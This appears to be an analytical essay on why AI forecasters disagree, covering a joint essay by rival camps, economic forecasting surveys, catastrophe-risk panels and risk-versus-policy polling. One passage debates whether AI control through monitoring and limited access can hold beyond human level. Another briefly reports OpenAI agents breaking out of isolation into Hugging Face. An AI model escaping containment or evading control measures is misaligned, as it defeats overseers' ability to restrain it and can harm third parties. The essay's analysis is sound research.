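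| Policies | Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned (6). Keep AI from controlling critical systems (7). Require transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers (8). Build expertise in government (9). Encourage useful AI to spread through the economy (10). |

Two points belong to more than one kind. Point 6 starts from the factual claim that nobody has solved alignment, and point 11 also asks governments to watch for a secret acceleration.

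The shared forecasts are weaker than they look. The signatories say it is "possible" that AI will beat benchmarks by 2028, but people could call an event possible whether they gave it a 10% or a 90% chance. They also say that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Their firmest forecast is that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029. The median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five could sign because "probably not" covers a 45% chance as well as a 1% chance.

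The conditional claims show more clearly where the two sides disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed. The *AI 2027* authors think it probably will. So the two sides disagree much more about whether strong AGI will come soon than about what it would mean if it did. But some of their agreement about what it would mean comes from the wording. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they believe an AI would need long experience of the outside world to become that capable. For them, a world with strong AGI has already gone through the slow steps they expect to hold AI back. A harder question would have been what happens if a company has such a system in its laboratory and nobody else has used it yet.

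### Why opposite forecasts led to the same policies

The shared policies are useful whichever forecast is right. If AI companies are about to automate their own research, the Asterisk essay calls for information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public before it is too late to intervene. If they aren't, the same information helps people manage ordinary harms. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread through the economy because they think that is how its benefits arrive, and both sides also see deployment as a way to learn about AI's risks and to equip defenders against cyberattacks. Because these policies are worth adopting even if there is no catastrophe to prevent, the case for them doesn't depend on a particular *p* in the decision rule.

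The agreement on keeping AI away from critical systems may not last as long. The joint text covers current systems, and in a footnote the *AI 2027* authors allow that people might later hand important decisions to AI that has been rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled. This makes no difference to a legislator for the next few years.

The essay leaves out the policies on which its authors would have had to compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software. They think drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calls for an industry-wide pause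 followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project described its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". That seems right for the policies on the list, but the remaining disagreements include the decisions that would require the largest sacrifices.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that agreeing on policy mattered more than sharing beliefs, and that even the easy measures would be a huge challenge. So far they have been right about the difficulty. Their 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reports no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, though Toner and colleagues mention some early transparency mandates. When opponents agree on a policy, legislators have one less excuse for doing nothing, but a divided or slow government can still fail to act.

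### What the authors didn't settle

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a coherent position between the two accounts. They describe each as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and reading of the evidence support one another, so mixing the two risks contradiction. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. This is also why they won't describe 2035 or 2045 or give dates with probabilities, which the other side complains about. They think detailed scenario forecasts are meaningful only to people who already hold the *AI 2027* view.

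Their own guide gives a reason to doubt their claim that no middle position exists. It separates their economic argument, that AI spreads slowly, from their safety argument, that people can keep AI under control, and says one can coherently accept either without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They probably mean that nobody can average the two accounts of superintelligence, and they have a better case for that.

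The clearest dispute remaining in the joint essay is over the safety argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that control without alignment is possible, not especially hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough. They would rely on auditing, monitoring, and giving a system only the access it needs. They compare the problem to phishing, where filtering out malicious email works better than trying to stop people from writing it.

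The AI Futures Project accepts control as a temporary measure while AI is near human level. It expects control to fail beyond that level, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. It points out that spy agencies don't rely on computer security alone, since they also have to worry about whether their staff are loyal. But it concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This dispute therefore depends largely on an earlier one, about whether AI can far exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea.

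Events since then have made it harder to claim that control is easy. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, and nobody thinks they were superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had applied known methods badly. But companies in a race may keep applying them badly, in which case it matters less that the methods would work if applied well.

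### The shared forecasts a year later

The authors expected that in early 2029 AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". A year and eight days after they published that, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Most readers would not have expected this in a world that "will probably still look basically like it does today", though one can defend the forecast on the grounds that a mathematician was involved, or that mathematics isn't science in the sense they meant. It would be surprising if the forecast held until 2029 on any ordinary reading.

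It has held up better on tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Some of the joint statement's authors no longer hold its forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo couldn't have agreed with it when *AI 2027* appeared, because his median was then 2028. By November 2025 his median had moved to 2030 and he could agree, "though only barely". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's measure of how long a coding task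 AI can complete was rising faster than previously assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

Then, in November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, such a figure had a chance of under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to strong AGI, and the chance of reaching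 it during 2028 must still be added, so Kokotajlo and Lifland can hardly both still think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

Strong AGI hasn't arrived, so the shared forecast could still be right and the new one wrong. METR estimates a doubling, but anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor needn't treat 1.7 as a refutation, because by Amdahl's law AI would speed research up by that much if it did 41% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest.

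Agreement between opponents is more convincing when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. These authors were reading the same benchmarks and measurements, so the pace of AI progress could surprise them all at once, as it surprised both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. The overlap was also partly a matter of timing, because it existed while Kokotajlo's dates were at their latest. If the same people had met in April 2025 or November 2026, they would have found the near-term disagreement that they couldn't find at the workshop.

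### The promised metrics

The joint essay ends by saying that its authors were working on metrics to tell the two futures apart before either arrived. No joint follow-up seems to have appeared. Each side has instead developed its own measures, which tend to track what matters in its account.

The AI Futures Project compares events with its AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November, the group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group gives more weight to this second measure, which bears on self-improvement.

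Narayanan and Kapoor's side is building tests of long, messy tasks. They have also moved closer to their opponents on which developments to watch. In September 2025 they explained why self-improvement wasn't a crux for them. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintained that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues now list measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda.

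*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also suggests indicators, reporting what its interviewees said would change their minds. In the 22 interviews that covered the question, coding ability came up eight times and faster research three times, with one participant looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Both abilities have improved quickly since, and the two camps already mostly agree about them. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to thinking of ideas and setting strategy. They knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two, where the camps differ, and they warn that little evidence may appear there until shortly before AI automates research completely.

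The expert review of AI-written papers comes closest to testing those upper rungs, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, reviewers should start accepting such papers well before the end of that year, since an AI better than the best human researchers could presumably write a publishable paper. If the gap on open-ended work is as persistent as Kapoor and colleagues think, reviewers should keep rejecting most of them. Neither side seems to have published a forecast of the acceptance rate.

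## Surveys that ask conditional questions

The people who signed the joint essay needed a workshop and several drafts to establish that they agreed about what strong AGI would mean but disagreed about whether it would come soon. Researchers can put both questions to hundreds of people at once in a survey. They ask each person how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are, and then what the person expects to happen in each case. For example, two economists might both think AI will add little to growth, one because she expects the technology to stall and the other because he expects companies to take decades to use it. An ordinary survey would record them as agreeing. If both were asked to assume rapid progress, she would forecast more growth than he would.

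Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used this design between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They studied the US economy rather than catastrophe, but they asked the same people about AI's capabilities, its effects and six policies, which few studies of AI risk have done.

The final sample in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The paper groups the company staff and policy researchers together as 52 "AI experts". The survey took about eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished and 121 met the criteria, so the expert sample contains only the few who were willing to spend that long on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title describes the economists as "leading",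 but only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known names such as Nobel prize-winners. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this changed little.

### Three kinds of world in 2030

The table gives examples from each scenario, the average probability economists assigned to it, and their median forecast of annual US growth from 2025 to 2029 if it happens.

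| Scenario for 2030 | Research | Software | Robots | Probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews a field as well as a capable PhD student | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Nearly all five-day freelance jobs | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Does years of research in months or days | Outdoes every freelance engineer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

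An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or habit might delay its use.

Most economists expected AI to improve a great deal but economic growth to barely change. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their median unconditional forecast was 2.5% annual growth in both 2030 and 2050, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. They explained that electricity and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back.

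Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, the superforecasters' 4% and the public's 4.5%. Forecasts varied more within groups than between them. A quarter of the AI experts expected 10% or more, and another quarter expected about 3% or less. Some of this caution may come from the forecasting screen, which displayed the historical figures prominently and may have kept respondents too close to them.

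### Dividing up the spread

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out whether people disagreed mainly about AI or about its effects. If you repeatedly picked a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then a growth rate from the range the person gave for that scenario, the growth rates would vary for four reasons. Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will occur and how fast the economy would grow in it, and forecasters disagree with one another about both.

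The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

On average they give rapid progress a 25% chance. If a draw lands on rapid progress, it is four times as likely to have come from A as from B, so the expected growth rate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. If it doesn't, the expected rate is 2.24%. Call the gap between these *d*, which here is 5.36 points, and let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress. Then

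$$\text{variance from disagreement about the scenario} = \text{Var}(p)\,d^2 = 0.15^2 \times 5.36^2 \approx 0.65.$$

Growth forecasts differ within each scenario, at 8% versus 6% under rapid progress and 2% versus 2.4% otherwise. Weighted by how likely each scenario is, this disagreement about AI's effects adds 0.19 to the variance. The total variance, including each forecaster's own uncertainty, is 6.05, so disagreement about AI progress accounts for 10.7% of it and disagreement about AI's effects for 3.1%.

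Now suppose that A expects only 4% growth under rapid progress and B expects 3%, and that nothing else changes. They disagree as much as before about AI progress, but less about its effects. The third column of the table shows the resulting shares, and the last column shows the actual result for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | A and B | A and B, smaller effects | Economists |
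|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 40.3% | 4.9% |
| Own uncertainty about growth within it | 7.8% | 47.4% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within it | 3.1% | 6.9% | 16.1% |

About five-sixths of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about what growth would be in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about the effects of capable AI, not about how quickly it will arrive. They found the same pattern in every group and for every outcome they analysed. It is most striking in AI experts' forecasts of how many adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios makes up 61.7% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario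 will occur makes up 0.7%.

### Was the small share bound to be small?

The example with A and B suggests that it was. Disagreement about the scenario is multiplied by *d*², so it can contribute little when people expect similar growth in every scenario. The economists' figures imply that *d* was only about one percentage point. Having two scenarios accounted for 5.1% of the total variance, including both doubt and disagreement about which would occur. At an average probability of 14%, disagreement could have contributed all of that 5.1% only if 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain against it. Even then, it would have contributed less than a third as much as the 16.1%.

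The finding still holds, because the economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Their disagreements about AI therefore can't explain much of why their growth forecasts differ. A later survey of other economists supports this. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice that in the first survey, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%.

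But the finding depends on the outcome and on who is forecasting. The same probabilities could produce a much larger share for an outcome on which the scenarios made a big difference, such as how many software engineers will have jobs, or among people who think rapid progress means 20% growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they capped growth at 10%, although some AI experts had forecast far more. The cap shrinks *d* for those people.

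The 16.1% also includes disputes that have little to do with AI. An economist who expects trade wars to hold growth down in any scenario adds to it, even if he agrees with his colleagues about everything AI will do. About 10.5 of the 16.1 points come from forecasts for slow or moderate progress, and 5.6 come from forecasts for rapid progress. The 5.6 points are a fairer measure of disagreement about powerful AI, and they are still many times larger than 0.3.

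Merging scenarios also hid some disagreement about AI. The researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, which a quarter of them put at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. If the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are a fair guide, I estimate that this disagreement accounts for a little over 1% of the total variance, which the decomposition counts as disagreement about effects. Counting it as disagreement about AI instead would multiply the 0.3% by about five without changing the conclusion.

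### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite view after comparing published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and much less over how quickly people would adopt it or how well it could replace human work.

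*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would profitably automate about 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. The highest is from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI automates most tasks within two decades. Cunningham complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that Acemoglu's forecast effectively assumes AI won't get any better. So Acemoglu and Epoch AI were partly answering different questions, and Cunningham is right that their figures don't show a dispute about economics.

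The difference remains even under a common scenario. Epoch AI's model gives growth above 20% when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. The median economist in the survey forecast 3.3% when asked to suppose AI that beats people at most tasks. Some of this gap reflects adoption, since a task that AI could do isn't automated until somebody uses AI to do it. But Cunningham counted adoption among the economic questions, which he thought people mostly agreed on. A model's results can also differ from what its builders expect. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, has said he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

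Cunningham compared models whose builders chose their own assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues compared people who all had to make the same assumptions. Karger and colleagues' evidence is better on why economists disagree with each other, but weaker on why economists disagree with people who expect explosive growth, because few such people took part.

### What the scenarios left open

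Each scenario combines thinking and physical work. Two people who both suppose "rapid progress" may imagine different machines, one that does research but has no body and another that does factory work. If they then give different growth rates, the decomposition attributes the difference to economics, though they really disagree about AI. The "rapid progress" scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely meets the description and another may imagine AI far beyond it.

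Karger and colleagues admit both problems but think they matter little. Respondents who departed from the descriptions in their written explanations mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That is reassuring about the averages, though the size of these departures could still vary widely. It also shows how the scenarios may fail in practice. If AI in 2030 does research as the rapid scenario describes but robots still struggle with dishwashers, the panel will have difficulty choosing the best overall match.

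The researchers also had to drop some answers. They calculated each person's forecast for slow or moderate progress from that person's other forecasts, and sometimes no possible forecast fitted. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 8% growth if it happens, but also say that growth will almost certainly be between 2% and 3%. According to the paper's text, the researchers removed 11–21% of economists' answers for this reason, depending on the question, but the paper's table shows about 6–16%. For growth to 2030, the table shows that they removed 7% of economists' answers and 38% of the public's.

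People are most likely to fail this test if they think rapid progress is fairly likely and would change the economy a lot. They would also have added most to the 0.3%, so removing them probably made that share smaller. Only 7% of economists' answers were removed, so the effect on the headline result can't be large. I would put much less weight on the decomposition for the public.

### Six policies

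Respondents then estimated how each of six policies would affect growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They made each estimate twice, once under their overall expectations and once assuming rapid progress. The instructions were to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt the policy, so these estimates come closer to the policy's own effect than the 2023 collaboration's conditional forecasts did. Respondents also said whether the government should adopt each policy.

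In the table, each pair of economists' median estimates for 2030 lists their overall expectation first, then their estimate assuming rapid progress.

| Policy | Effect on growth (points) | Effect on participation (points) | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Longer and more generous unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
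| "Manhattan Project" spending 0.4% of GDP a year on AI | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use for AI | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed public job at $15 an hour or more | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy would, but they liked it least. The public was four times as likely as economists to support it, although the two groups' forecasts were similar. The public expected the policy to raise participation by 2 points in either case, and growth by 0.1 points. The two groups also had similar expectations for the economy as a whole.

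Some of the remaining disagreement may come from values, but the economists also made many factual claims in their written comments that the two estimates don't capture. They called the programme "expensive make-work", doubted that officials could find useful jobs for people, and expected it to draw workers away from more productive employers. Members of the public may disagree with them about how well a government would run such a scheme. To separate this from values, the researchers could have asked for views on a job guarantee whose jobs were assumed to be as useful as private ones.

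They also asked about support only once, without supposing any scenario. An economist who opposes the guarantee today may be picturing an economy with 5% unemployment. Several economists wrote that under rapid progress the programme could put a floor under the labour market. The more economists would change their minds in that case, the more of the 43-point gap is a disagreement about which world to plan for. The survey doesn't show how many would, because it collected estimated effects for both cases but didn't ask about support in either.

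The professionals differed more in their support for the Manhattan Project. Far more economists than superforecasters supported it, with only 21.1% of superforecasters in favour, though both groups expected it to raise growth a little. The superforecasters may have doubted that the money was well spent. But a programme meant to speed up AI also makes rapid progress more likely, which gives anyone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous a reason to oppose it, whatever they forecast for growth and jobs.

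### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the same scenarios to ask about catastrophe. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers every month or so, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The wave described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

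| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Supposing rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

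Scenarios matter far more here than they did for growth, and so does disagreement about them. But that disagreement can't account for the widest gaps between the camps. If two people accepted the median expert's conditional figures, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their risk estimates for 2100 would differ fivefold. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration differed more than 160-fold, though on a more extreme outcome. People also disagree much less about the scenarios than those two would. In February 2026, the panel's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 15%. On the expert's conditional figures, shifting 5 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise the overall risk by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of any large gap must therefore come from disagreement about what rapid AI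 progress would lead to.

The panel's figures are also lower than those from the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' median was 12% on a question that assumed nothing about AI progress, even though AI has since improved faster than forecasters expected. The most likely reason is that the two studies recruited different kinds of experts. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, while the panel drew heavily on highly cited researchers and staff of large AI companies.

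Superforecasters sometimes expect more harm from AI than experts do. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree widely only about enormous disasters.

### Whether news has narrowed the gap

The panel can also show how opinion changes over time, because many of the same people answer repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's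 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the two groups' averages narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

The gap halved in nine months without an organised debate. Superforecasters moved further, which makes sense if AI's progress had surprised them more. Dropouts can't explain the change, as they might have in 2022, because the comparison includes only people who answered both times. The shift was still modest, and the measure is noisy. Across the whole panel, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

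The evidence on timelines is less clear. Between the economic survey and the panel's February wave, the median probability of rapid progress by 2030 rose from 10% to 20% among experts and from 10% to 15% among superforecasters. The two groups didn't move closer together. The surveys used different samples, so recruitment may explain some of the rise. On catastrophe, the institute's published highlights give the median expert's figures but no earlier ones, so they don't show whether the old gap has closed.

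In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, up from three that earlier models had solved between them, so the improvement was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. The experts had still badly misjudged how soon a model would reach 33%.

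Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of that wave's questions. For example, the median expert predicted that the world would have 92 gigawatts of capacity in very large data centres by 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 86. But their written explanations differed a great deal. Some attributed the building boom to a financial bubble, and others to AI agents that would let companies earn far more without hiring. If the bubble bursts, people who gave the same number for 2030 will have opposite reasons to revise it.

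## Whether people who share a probability support the same policy

Economists and the public gave similar forecasts for a public job guarantee but disagreed sharply about whether to have one. Similarly, two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% could want opposite laws. To check, researchers have to record each person's probability and preferred policy and publish how the two are related, which hardly anyone has done.

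### Surveys that record both

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing whether experts who share a probability support the same policy. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. They chose among four positions on when to build AGI, from never to as fast as possible, and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8.

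In Field's survey, beliefs about the danger and preferences about pace are correlated. But Field didn't ask respondents for a probability, so we can't compare the policy preferences of those who share one. The correlations may also be weak. Field's chart includes any correlation of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The comparison between professions relies on very few safety researchers. Their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them.

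Some of Field's respondents agreed with two statements that sound opposed. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If nearly everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

The audience for Soares's talk at Harvard was similar. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the risk below 40%. Even if everyone who didn't agree was in that 43%, about 84% of the group supported the statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* doesn't give the exact figure, although Kestin and Soares had matched each person's answers. The statement names no law or tradeoff, so someone who thought the risk was fairly low could accept it.

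Only one poll of the public cross-tabulates belief that AI will probably cause human extinction with the priority voters give AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. By subtraction, about 2% did both, 4% named AI without thinking extinction likely, and 69% did neither.

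| | Names AI as a top issue | Doesn't | Share of row naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | about 7% |
| Doesn't think so | 4% | 69% | about 5% |

The two rows are practically the same, given the rounding. Naming a top issue is a demanding test, and some of the 25% may favour strict laws without ever thinking about them when voting. Others may believe that no politician could prevent the disaster, which means a very small *r* in the decision rule. Some may not have meant "likely" very seriously.

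Some people who don't expect AI to do harm overall also support regulating it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, but only 42% expect AI's effects on the country to be negative, so at least 23% must hold the first view without the second. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, reports that 64% of US adults want an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That figure seems to come from the survey of 2,000 adults in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents rated the replacement of people and extinction among the top reasons against developing such AI, so the 64% probably includes people with different worries.

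Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) introduces a question for the University of Chicago center's regular poll of economists, about how worrying the AI investment boom is. It mentions P(doom) only in passing before turning to overvalued shares and the roughly $800 billion that the largest cloud companies are investing this year. An economist who is very worried about AI risk in this sense may therefore think extinction absurd.

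### When dislike of a policy lowers the estimate

Field's correlation could arise because people's policy views affect their beliefs about risk. Someone who hates the idea of a government deciding how fast companies may work could, for that reason, become less willing to believe in the danger. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. They had Americans read a scientific statement about how much the planet would warm this century, paired with either government regulation or the free market, through profitable green technology, as the remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the temperature forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 55% did when it was the market. Democrats' answers didn't change with the remedy.

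Liberals did the same thing in an experiment about violent break-ins. People who favoured gun control played down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The decision rule treats the probability *p* and the policy's cost *c* as separate inputs, but disputes about the two are hard to separate if a policy's cost influences the probability a person reports. A survey would then record a dispute about cost as a dispute about probability. Suppose that the evidence Alice and Bob have seen supports 10%, and that Bob, who strongly opposes the proposed ban, says 1%. An organiser could spend weeks showing him evidence about AI without changing his estimate, while proposing a policy he found acceptable might raise it in an afternoon.

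Some of this has a more innocent explanation. The remedy a person proposes can be evidence about that person, so a Republican who thinks climate scientists want more regulation has some reason to discount their forecast when it comes with a call for regulation. People raise similar suspicions about AI. Clark Center Forum notes that cynics see why laboratories about to sell shares would talk up the power of their technology, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing for a stock market listing.

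Nobody seems to have published a version of the climate experiment about AI, though it would be easy to run. Everyone would read the same summary of the risk, half with a ban attached and half with a well-funded safety programme, and then give a probability. Organisers can also ask for probabilities before they mention any policy, although most people who follow the debate have already heard of the bans. Stipulating a probability helps too, because people can say which policy they would want at 10% without conceding that 10% is right.

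### Serious about the danger, divided about the remedy

Public positions from 2026 offer a rougher test, since several people who take the danger very seriously want different policies. Geoffrey Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and wants to pause development now. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and it reflects several basic debates that he thinks nobody will settle until it is too late to change course. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright prohibition.

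Amodei wants a slower pace. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than Irving's. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that giving up on AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing it would be reckless.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, originally gave a similar reason for competing at the frontier. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have laboratories focused on safety in the lead. That reason would disappear if governments could stop everyone, so it depends heavily on Amodei's view that a halt is infeasible.

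In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown inside the US could make the risk very small. Amodei never quite says so. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

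Lifland and Amodei could agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about whether China would follow an American halt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they both put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the US merely slows down, 10% if it halts and China follows, and 60% if it halts and China takes the lead. If *q* is the chance that China follows, a halt is the safer choice when

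$$0.1q + 0.6(1-q) < 0.3, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.6.$$

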